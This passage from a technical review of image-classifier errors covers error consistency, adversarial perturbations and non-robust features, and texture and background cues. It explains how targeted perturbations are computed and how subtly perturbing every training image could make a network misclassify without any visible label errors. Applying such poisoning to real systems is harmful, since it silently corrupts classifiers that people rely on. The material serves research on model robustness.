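Here p is the average accuracy. κ is 0 if every image has the same success rate, and 1 if every image is either always classified correctly or always misclassified. So κ between runs measures how much the images differ in difficulty for that design, and it can be large even though the random variation in each run is independent of the others.

Pictures of medium difficulty contribute little to κ. If half the pictures in a collection had a success rate of 36.2% and half had 60.7%, like the two from Jordan's experiment, κ would be only 0.06. Values above 0.5 require many pictures that nearly all runs classify correctly and others that nearly all runs misclassify.

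Many ImageNet pictures are very easy or very hard for every network. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) found that all the networks it compared were right on 46.0% of the test photographs and all were wrong on 11.5%, apart from label errors. If the networks decided the remaining 42.5% independently and were each right on 70% of them, their accuracy would be about 76% and κ between any two would be 0.51. This slightly overstates κ, because a limited number of networks will all be right or all be wrong on some pictures by chance. Even so, it suggests that most of the similarity on ImageNet could come from the very easy and very hard pictures. When Meding and colleagues removed those pictures, the networks differed clearly.

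### Why the errors coincide

Shared errors could come from wrong labels, from pictures that any viewer would find hard, or from something that the networks have in common.

Wrong labels can raise κ a great deal. Suppose that 3% of the labels in a test collection are wrong and that two classifiers both recognise the true object in those pictures. The tester scores both as wrong. If each has a measured accuracy of 90% and their other errors are independent, both are scored as wrong on about 3.5% of the pictures, instead of the 1% expected by chance. This gives a κ of 0.28, even though the classifiers' real errors are independent.

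This objection applies least to the experiment with line drawings. People named 87% of the drawings correctly, so most of the labels must be right and most of the drawings can't be especially hard to recognise. The networks still failed on more than three quarters of them, so wrong labels and drawings that are hard for any viewer can't explain most of those failures.

Difficulty that people can see probably matters more on ordinary photographs. In a study by Meding and colleagues, people predicted which ImageNet photographs all networks would get right and which all would get wrong, with 81.4% accuracy. Some of the hard photographs must therefore look hard to people, perhaps because the object is small or the scene is cluttered. Mania and colleagues left open the reasons for the similarity.

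Shared training data may also explain why different networks fail on the same images. All sixteen networks in the 2020 experiments learned from the same ImageNet photographs. They may have learned the same helpful and misleading patterns, which would also help explain why an adversarial perturbation computed for one network often fools another. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested five networks with much more varied training, on collections ranging from 1.3 million to 3.6 billion pictures. The test photographs were grey, with some of their pixels turned black or white at random.

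These five networks agreed far less. Their average κ was about zero on photographs without noise and at most 0.18 at any noise level. On the noisy photographs, average κ was 0.361 between people of different age groups, including four-year-olds, and 0.127 between networks and people.

The contrast with the earlier experiment would fit with shared training data causing much of the agreement, but other differences could also have produced it. The five networks varied widely in accuracy on noisy photographs, which limits how high κ can be. Huber and colleagues also used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This removed many very hard or wrongly labelled photographs, which raise κ. Each noise level had only 80 photographs. Only one of the ten pairs of networks had learned from the same collection, so the average mixes the effect of data with the effects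 of design and size. A cleaner test would train the same design on two separate collections of equal size, then compare the κ between those two networks with the κ between two networks trained on one collection.

### Whether the wrong labels match

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right. If one network labels a dragonfly "manhole cover" and the other labels it "banana", κ counts this as agreement. Whether the wrong labels match matters for diagnosing the cause. If both networks output "manhole cover", they may well rely on the same misleading pattern, but if their labels are unrelated, the image may only be hard to classify.

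Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed the formula to take account of this. Their version, CAPA, uses the scores that the models give to every label. For each image, they multiply the two models' scores for a label and add up the products over all labels. The sum is the probability that the models would agree if each picked a label at random according to its scores, and its average over all images replaces c_obs. The expected agreement also changes:

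c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) / (K − 1)

K is the number of labels, and p1 and p2 are now the models' average scores for the true label. Dividing by K − 1 accounts for how rarely two independent wrong answers match when there are many labels.

In the earlier example, two classifiers are each 90% accurate and are both wrong on 6% of the images. Their κ is 0.56 whatever their wrong labels are, but their CAPA depends on how often those labels match. If there are 1,000 labels and each classifier gives its chosen label a score of 1, CAPA is about 0.58 when the labels match on all the shared errors and about 0.26 when they match on none. It is about 0.35 when they match on 27.7% of the shared errors, the rate for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on Alcorn and colleagues' rendered objects.

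*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) instead reports two numbers. One is κ, as above. The other, misclassification agreement, measures how often two observers' wrong labels match on the pictures both get wrong, again corrected for chance. The study used the same 16 categories as before and 14 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and reduced contrast, at various strengths. When contrast was strongly reduced, people mostly got the same pictures wrong but seldom gave them the same wrong label. Moderate noise and moderate blur produced similar κ between people, but their wrong labels matched much more often under noise. Two observers can therefore have a high κ and still give different wrong labels.

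### Newer and more capable models

Xu and colleagues compared people with 31 models, including vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with captions. Earlier comparisons often grouped mild and severe distortions together, so the team sorted distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. They left out those so severe that people could only guess, because agreement between two guessing observers is uninformative. They then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people on the same pictures.

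The vision-language models made the most human-like errors overall. On moderately difficult pictures, convolutional networks such as ResNet, which slide small filters across the picture, made more human-like errors than most vision transformers, which compare patches of the picture with each other. On severely distorted pictures, the transformers' errors were about as human-like as those of the vision-language models, and the convolutional networks' errors were less so. No model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

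Dividing by human agreement does not remove the limit that unequal accuracies place on κ. Under severe blur, for example, κ between convolutional networks and people approached zero. But these networks recognised few of the blurred pictures, and a network that gets almost everything wrong will have a κ near zero with anyone who is right fairly often. The vision-language models' better results also can't be attributed to their design alone, because they learned from different and usually much larger collections than most of the other networks, which used ImageNet. Xu and colleagues say that the role of training remains unclear.

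Their numbers measure agreement with people, so two vision-language models could both make fairly human-like errors and still fail on different pictures. In the broadest recent comparison between models, which is about text, Goel and colleagues used the answers of 130 language models to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and computed CAPA between models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, by both CAPA and ordinary error consistency.

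Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions could explain this. They ranked the questions by how many models answered them correctly and found about the same similarity at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest. Questions with a wrong answer key would mostly be among the hardest, so such errors are also unlikely to explain the whole trend.

Goel and colleagues found a steeper trend among models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, often on similar data, than among models without this training. For example, CAPA between a Falcon3 model and Llama 3.1, both transformers of similar size, was 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it. They infer that training data and tuning may matter more than design. But CAPA between the tuned Llama and a Falcon3 model with a different design, Mamba, was only 0.07. A different design may therefore reduce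 shared errors considerably, unless the two Falcon3 models also differed in their tuning data.

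## Experiments on non-robust features

A perturbation computed to fool one network often fools others, so it can't depend entirely on quirks of that network. Perturbed images are easier to experiment on than ordinary photographs because the researcher knows exactly how each one differs from its original.

To compute a perturbation, an attacker picks a target label, such as "frog" for a picture of a dog. Software calculates how slight changes to each pixel value would affect the network's score for "frog", moves all the values a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this, often 100 times. Whenever the total change exceeds a fixed limit, the software shrinks it. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A common limit for CIFAR-10 pictures is 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in such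 a picture, this is about 0.009 each, or little more than two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. The network then classifies the picture as a frog, although people still see a dog.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial perturbations change faint patterns that predict the label in new photographs as well as in the training set. Many researchers had regarded the resulting errors as flaws in the network, and blamed either overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training pictures, or the number of pixel values that an attacker can adjust.

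### Definitions and a two-feature example

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. It might measure how furry the picture looks or add up a faint pattern of pixels. They shift and scale every feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, their definitions are:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0.
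- A useful feature is robustly useful if the average of min y·f(x + δ) is at least γ, for some γ > 0. The minimum is over all perturbations δ that the attacker may use on that image.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition, but its average under the worst perturbations falls below zero.

Suppose that software measures two features of each image:

A = 2y + noise with a spread (standard deviation) of 1

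B = 0.1y + noise with a spread of 0.02

The sign of A gives the wrong label for about 2.3% of images, because the noise has to exceed two standard deviations to flip it. For B the noise has to exceed five, which happens about three times in ten million, so B is a much better predictor. An attacker who can shift each measurement by up to 0.2 can lower the average of A for images with y = +1 from 2 to 1.8, which raises A's error rate only to 3.6%. The same shift lowers the average of B from 0.1 to −0.1, so B gives the wrong label almost every time. On the scale that Ilyas and colleagues use, A's usefulness drops from 0.89 to 0.80, while B's drops from 0.98 to −0.98.

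Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it favours B. If the noise in A is independent of the noise in B, the most accurate classifier uses the sign of 2A + 250B, where each weight is the signal divided by the square of the noise. For a typical image with y = +1, this sum is 4 + 25 = 29. After the attack it is 3.6 − 25 = −21.4, so the classifier gives the wrong label. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly compute perturbations and train the network on the perturbed images, which penalises reliance on B. The resulting classifier would rely mostly on A, so it would withstand the attack but make more errors on normal images.

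Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty because every dataset has such features. Suppose that a third quantity, C, is zero in every real photograph. Then A + 1000C is exactly as useful as A, but changing C by 0.01 reverses it, even though C predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such combinations but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation.

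C also illustrates how a flaw could be specific to one network. Because C never varies in the training photographs, training does not correct the weight that a network happens to give it. An attacker could exploit this weight, but another network would probably give C a different weight.

### A training set that makes networks harder to attack

For their first dataset, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each training picture, say of a dog, they took another at random, say of a ship. They adjusted the ship's pixels until the network's second-to-last layer produced nearly the same numbers as it did for the dog, and labelled the result "dog". The features that this network uses now match the label. Any other features should still come from the ship, and since the ship picture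 was chosen at random, they should not predict the label.

Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. It labelled 85.4% of normal test pictures correctly, and 21.85% when they attacked it with perturbations of size 0.5. A network trained in the ordinary way on the original pictures scored 95.25% and 0%. As a control, they constructed the pictures again with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. A network trained on those pictures scored 87.68% on normal pictures and 0% under attack.

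Changing the training images can therefore make a network harder to attack, even with the same training method. But the protection was much weaker than that of the adversarially trained network, which scored 70.9% under the same attack.

### Learning real labels from mislabelled pictures

The better-known constructions do the reverse and leave only non-robust features to predict the correct label. Ilyas and colleagues chose a random target label for each training picture, computed a perturbation that made an ordinary network give this label, and stored the perturbed picture with the target as its label. A picture of a dog perturbed towards "ship" became a training example of a ship. To a person, the collection looks like ordinary photographs with randomly assigned labels.

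In another version, the researchers replaced the random targets with a fixed rule: the target was always the next label on the list. They perturbed every dog image towards "frog" and labelled it "frog", did the same to every frog image with "horse", and so on. They trained new networks from scratch on each collection and tested them on normal photographs with their true labels. Restricted ImageNet, the larger source, groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine kinds of animal.

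| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is the more surprising one, because the visible content of the training pictures points to the wrong label. The new network had been shown dogs only under the label "frog", so if it had learned from their shapes, it would have called every dog a frog and scored close to zero on the normal test. Instead, it got 43.7% of normal pictures right.

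The two-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose we perturb an image with y = +1 towards −1 and label it −1. A is now about 1.8 and B about −0.1. A network trained on such images can learn either that high values of A mean −1 or that negative values of B do. The rule for B also holds for normal images, so a network that learns it will classify them correctly, whereas one that learns the rule for A will get them wrong. If the perturbation had changed C instead, the network might have learned to predict the label from C, which is useless on normal images because C is always zero there.

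Ilyas and colleagues also scored the fixed-target network on test pictures whose labels they had shifted by the same rule, so that "frog" counted as correct for a dog. It got 16.2% of these right, so it relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones. The result reversed when they computed the perturbations with a robust network, which mostly ignores faint patterns. A network trained on the resulting pictures scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

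Dogs make up 118 of Restricted ImageNet's 203 original categories, so a network that always predicted "dog" could score about 58% if the test photographs are spread evenly over those categories. However, training on the relabelled collections does not encourage this, since random targets make all nine labels about equally common and the fixed rule gives every dog a label other than "dog".

Medical images also contain such features. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Networks trained only on the perturbed and relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides (11% by guessing) and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (50% by guessing). These figures average the accuracy for each label, so common and rare labels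 count equally.

### Leakage and copying

A perturbation might also carry a small amount of its target's visible features. For example, perturbing a picture of a dog towards "ship" could make it very slightly bluer. In the random-target collection, the original content is unrelated to the new labels, so even a faint trace of blue could teach the network a real association between blue and ships. In the two-feature example, the perturbation adds 0.2 to A on every image with target +1 and subtracts 0.2 on every image with target −1. Since A is otherwise unrelated to the target, a network could learn from this shift that high values of A indicate +1.

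Goh (2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He took ten provably robust features from a simple robust classifier and trained another simple classifier on the random-target pictures using only those features. It labelled 23.5% of the normal test pictures correctly. Goh describes this as at least 23.5 points out of 88, but 88% is the result for Restricted ImageNet, and the matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Guessing accounts for 10 of the 23.5 points, but a more complex classifier might have found more leakage, so Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound.

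When Ilyas and colleagues computed the random-target perturbations with a robust network, the new network still scored 25.2% on normal pictures. Such perturbations should contain few non-robust features, so this result also suggests leakage.

Leakage cannot easily explain the fixed-target result, because the visible features there point firmly to the wrong label and a slight shift doesn't reverse them. After training on the fixed-target collection, Goh's classifier scored 6.81% on normal pictures, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that experiment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept the concern about random targets in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), and say it was one of the main reasons they designed the fixed-target version. Mouton and colleagues used random targets, so leakage could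 account for part of their medical results.

Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network may be copying the old one, whose answers determined the labels. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the experiments also work when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be recovering the old one's parameters. It could still be learning the same features, but this is what Engstrom and colleagues claim happens. If those features were useless on normal photographs, a network that relied on them would do badly on such photographs.

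### Perturbations that exploit a flaw

Nakkiran tried to construct perturbations that contain no useful features. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more that differed only in the random seed. At each step, he changed the image so that the attacked network moved towards the target label while the other ten kept giving the original one. The resulting perturbations fooled the attacked network in 98.6% of cases, nearly as often as ordinary ones (99.6%). But they made a newly trained ResNet-18 give the target label in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations.

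He then repeated the fixed-target experiment. A network trained on pictures with ordinary perturbations classified 23.7% of normal test pictures correctly, but one trained on pictures with non-transferring perturbations classified only 2.5% correctly. When he shifted the test labels by the rule, the second network scored 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible content. The non-transferring perturbations evidently exploited something in the attacked network that does not help to classify photographs.

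Nakkiran also trained a vulnerable classifier on data that, he argues, has no non-robust features. The pictures were all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can tolerate a change of 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test picture. The network was robust if he stopped after a single pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels had made it fragile.

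Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some perturbations use features of the data, and that removing every flaw from a network would therefore still leave it open to attack. Nakkiran accepts that some perturbations use features and others do not, and finds that the standard way of computing perturbations produces the kind that does.

The two sides' numbers differ on the smaller question of whether networks prefer non-robust features to visible ones when both predict the training labels. Engstrom and colleagues cite the scores of 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that they do. In Nakkiran's version with ordinary perturbations, the network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, which suggests the opposite. He used a different network and larger perturbations, and when he limited their size in another way, the scores were 33.2% and 27.3%, which again favor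 non-robust features. The preference therefore seems to depend on the details of the experiment, although every version with ordinary perturbations gave more than the 10% expected from guessing.

Nakkiran pointed out a practical consequence of the fixed-target experiment, which is that an attacker who can slightly change every training picture can make a network misclassify normal pictures without changing any labels. Perturbing each dog towards "frog" and keeping the label "dog" teaches the network that faint frog patterns mean "dog". By the symmetry of the labels, the CIFAR-10 result implies that such a network would assign 43.7% of normal pictures the label one place before the correct one on the list, although a person checking the training set would find nothing wrong.

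### Why perturbations transfer between networks

If perturbations change patterns that predict labels in the data, they should transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs will learn many of the same faint patterns, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern will affect every network that uses it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50, to measure how well each design could learn the ResNet-50's non-robust features. The designs that scored higher on normal test pictures were also fooled more often by perturbations computed for the ResNet-50. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they did not transfer and a new network trained on pictures containing them learned nothing useful.

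*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the vulnerability to overlap between a network's representations of different concepts. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap and a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would also make perturbations transfer between them. Experiments in synthetic settings show that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. It is less clear how overlap alone would let a new network learn real labels from the fixed-target pictures.

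In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary training with labels. They tried three methods that learn from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. After each kind of training, they added a single layer, trained with labels, to classify the network's outputs.

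Li and colleagues applied these methods to CIFAR-10 pictures that they had built from either a robust or an ordinary network, as in the first construction of Ilyas and colleagues. In ordinary training with labels, the two kinds of picture had worked about equally well. To compare the methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved on normal pictures. For pictures with robust features, the ratio was at least 0.791 under every method, but for pictures with non-robust features it fell as low as 0.307. Perturbations also transferred well between network designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

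Their further tests narrow this conclusion. When they extracted non-robust features from a network trained by contrastive learning, those features gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under ordinary training. Contrastive learning therefore has useful non-robust features that differ from the ones ordinary training picks up.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "useful". Ilyas and colleagues count a pattern as useful if it predicts labels in the data, and the fixed-target result meets that standard. Li and colleagues also require that other training methods be able to exploit the pattern. Engstrom and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that only certain network designs might be able to learn the non-robust features in a dataset. For safety, the finding suggests a way to reduce shared errors. Two networks trained by different methods should be harder to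 fool with one perturbation than two that differ only in design.

### Telling the two kinds of perturbation apart

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a perturbation uses features of the data. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of the attacked network with different seeds and averaged the copies' scores for each label. Their measure is the distance between the average scores for the original and the perturbed picture, divided by the usual distance between real pictures of the two labels, such as dog and frog. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' scores about as much as replacing a real dog picture with a real frog picture would. If the value is near 0, the perturbation exploits a weakness of the attacked network alone, and Crawford and colleagues call the perturbed picture an adversarial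 bug.

On CIFAR-10, the mix of perturbations depended on their size. When Crawford and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 1/255, 64.3% of the successful perturbations had a value below 0.10. This share fell to 39.6% at a limit of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest perturbations often exploit flaws of one network, while the largest nearly always change features that its copies also use.

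In a replication of the earlier experiments, training on pictures with ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% accuracy on normal pictures when the perturbations had random targets and 33.4% when the targets were fixed. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, accuracy was 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for fixed ones, about the same as guessing.

Next they altered the perturbed pictures with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. 95.1% of the pictures with ordinary perturbations kept the target label. Only 3.9% of those with non-transferring perturbations kept it, and 85.7% returned to the label of the source picture. The network had been trained to give the same label despite these alterations, so the 95.1% may not hold for others, such as a different camera angle.

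The two kinds of perturbation correspond fairly well to random and systematic errors. A non-transferring perturbation causes an error that disappears when developers retrain the network with another seed, and usually also when the picture changes slightly. An ordinary perturbation causes an error that recurs in copies of the network and survives small alterations. Faint, measurable patterns in the picture that normally go with another label also predict this error. People can't see these patterns, so nobody looking through the misclassified pictures could describe them as a slice, as they might if they noticed snow on stop signs. To a safety engineer, both errors are systematic, because the attacked network repeats them on identical pixels. Crawford and colleagues add that the two kinds of perturbation probably lie on a spectrum.

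The distinction matters for repairs because a training method can remove flaws without reducing the network's reliance on non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for parameter values at which slight changes hardly increase the error. At a limit of 1/255, it reduced the share of perturbations with a value below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average size of perturbation needed to change features of the data stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

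The measure also helps explain why the robust training set protects networks so poorly. In the replication, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the adversarially trained network still labelled 61.6% of attacked pictures correctly, while a network trained on the robust set labelled only 2.0% correctly. Li and colleagues had found a similar gap and concluded that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found that most of the successful perturbations changed features that copies of the network shared. They infer that the robust pictures still contained some non-robust features, which the new network learned.

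### From computed errors to ordinary photographs

These experiments all explain errors that researchers caused by computing changes to images. Software finds such a perturbation by searching a huge number of possible changes for one that raises the score of a chosen label, and ordinary photography involves no such search. In the two-feature example, relying on B reduces errors on unmodified images, because chance noise almost never reverses B. So even if a network relies heavily on non-robust features, they need not be why it labels an unmodified photograph of a dragonfly "manhole cover".

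Non-robust features could cause errors without an attacker if the images a classifier receives in use differ from its training images, for instance because a new camera blurs a faint pattern. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical networks on images with added noise, blur, compression and similar damage. On the tissue slides, an ordinary network's score fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while that of an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features, fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. The adversarially trained networks did better on the damaged images in four of the five collections. But this damage was artificial, and separate tests are needed to show whether robust training also reduces errors on natural photographs.

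Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, claim that non-robust features mislead networks on unmodified photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The ordinary network was wrong and the adversarially trained one right on 2,140 photographs (4.28%), about 18% of the ordinary network's errors. When they filtered out fine detail, where they expect non-robust features to lie, the ordinary network labelled 31.8% of those 2,140 photographs correctly. The same filter lowered its accuracy to 85.1% on photographs that both networks had originally labelled correctly.

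The selection of photographs makes this result hard to interpret. The ordinary network gets all 2,140 photographs wrong, so changing its answers can only raise the score. Some of the photographs may be like the pictures in Jordan's experiment, which a network gets right with one seed and wrong with another. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but others replaced them, so the group's size hardly changed. Random errors on photographs with two nearly tied labels would produce the same turnover.

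Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail of the misclassified photographs onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network then gave the source photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, little more than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 labels. They conclude that the detail causes the error only in combination with the photograph it came from. If so, it differs from the kind of pattern the fixed-target experiment requires, which predicts the same label in many pictures. A useful comparison would apply the same filter to photographs on which two ordinary networks with different seeds disagree. Any recovery there would show how much of the 31.8% the selection alone can produce.

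## Experiments on texture, background, pose and framing

Ordinary photographs also contain spurious cues that could mislead a network. These are visible patterns that occur with a label in the training data but do not make the object what it is. After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that networks associate wood with nails, snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

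Looking through errors can suggest a cause but not confirm it, because a misclassified photograph usually differs from others in background, lighting, pose and size at once. Researchers therefore try to change one property and keep the rest constant. Alcorn and colleagues did this for pose with their rendered objects. Hendrycks and colleagues give a single example for colour, in which a network confidently labelled a photograph "banana" but labelled it correctly after they altered its colours. Larger experiments have examined texture, background and framing.

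### Pictures whose shape and texture conflict

A texture is a pattern that looks much the same all over a region, such as fur or a wall of bottles. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, designed the cue-conflict pictures to test whether networks classify objects by texture or by shape. They took 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, keeping only those that four networks all classified correctly. Then they used software to redraw one picture with the surface patterns of another. One result has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 gives "Indian elephant" a score of 0.64.

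When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The share was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet. These shares exclude answers that matched neither cue, which made up roughly one in five answers for both people and ResNet-50, based on figures from the later error-consistency study.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the training photographs cause this preference by redrawing every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It also withstood noise and most other distortions better than an ordinary ResNet-50, though not blur. Its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, but training on both sets and then again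 on the normal photographs alone raised this to 76.7%.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on redrawn pictures raised accuracy on the natural photographs in ImageNet-A by just 0.13 percentage points, or about ten photographs. If texture alone caused most errors on these photographs, the training should have removed many of them, so texture alone can't explain most of the errors. It could still contribute to many of them, because a photograph with a misleading texture may also have an unusual background, and correcting for one would not be enough.

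### Texture in the photographs of ImageNet-A

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, argue that texture does explain the errors on ImageNet-A. They ran 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped" and "waffled", through ResNet-50 and recorded how often each texture received each object label. The network labelled about 25,000 of the pictures (7%) with a confidence close to 1, although none of them shows an object. They then compared the network's scores for each photograph with its typical responses to each texture, and assigned the photograph the texture that matched best. By this method, more than 90% of ImageNet-A photographs have a texture other than the most common one for their true label.

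With 56 textures, a high rate of mismatch is easy to get. If the method assigned textures evenly at random, about 98% of photographs would have a different texture from the usual one for their label. It is more relevant that in up to 60% of the photographs, the assigned texture was the usual one for the network's wrong label and not for the true one. But the method tends to produce this result whatever the photograph contains. For example, if ResNet-50 labels a dragonfly "honeycomb" because of something in the background, its scores will resemble its scores for honeycomb-like textures, so the method will assign such a texture even if the photograph contains none.

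Hoak and colleagues checked their method against human judgement. Ten students each chose the best of four textures for 200 ImageNet photographs, and they agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The method evidently picks up some textures that people also see. However, the photographs came from ImageNet's ordinary test collection, and ResNet-50 labels most of those correctly. The circularity matters most for photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. A better test would change the texture of ImageNet-A photographs and count how many labels become correct.

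### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the cue-conflict experiment. The texture in its pictures also contains colours and pieces of outline, and it covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring texture from relying on it. A network that follows texture when texture and shape conflict may still do well on a photograph with little texture.

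They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted the overall outline by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as a wheel or an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the photographs grey. Twenty people did the same task, and each saw any given photograph in only one version. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. CLIP is a vision-language model.

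| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shapes were disrupted, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The modern version of ResNet-50 relies on it considerably less despite having the same design, so better training can reduce this reliance.

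But the two changes were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter, at nearly the same setting, left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have lowered accuracy much more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge could affect a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

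The two studies agree on more than their titles suggest. Both found that older networks need the overall outline less than expected. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle, and Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the true label in its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Both also found that ResNet-50 depends on fine surface detail more than people do. It lost about 20% of its accuracy after smoothing, compared with 2% for people.

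Researchers still disagree about whether texture is the most important cue, and the answer depends partly on definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Under their definition, a network that responds to small bottle-shaped patterns anywhere in the picture would be biased towards texture, but Burgert and colleagues would describe it as reliant on local shape.

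Neither experiment shows directly why networks misclassify ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the highest confidence, so they measured what a network needs to get easy photographs right. ResNet-50 depended more on colour when they trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on pictures taken from above. Developers of a road camera would therefore have to repeat the experiment with their own network and pictures.

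### Objects on exchanged backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine groups, including dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut out the objects with software and pasted each one onto the background of another photograph, which came from the same group in one version and from a random group in the other. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background in both versions, so the gap in accuracy between them measures how much the network relies on a suitable background.

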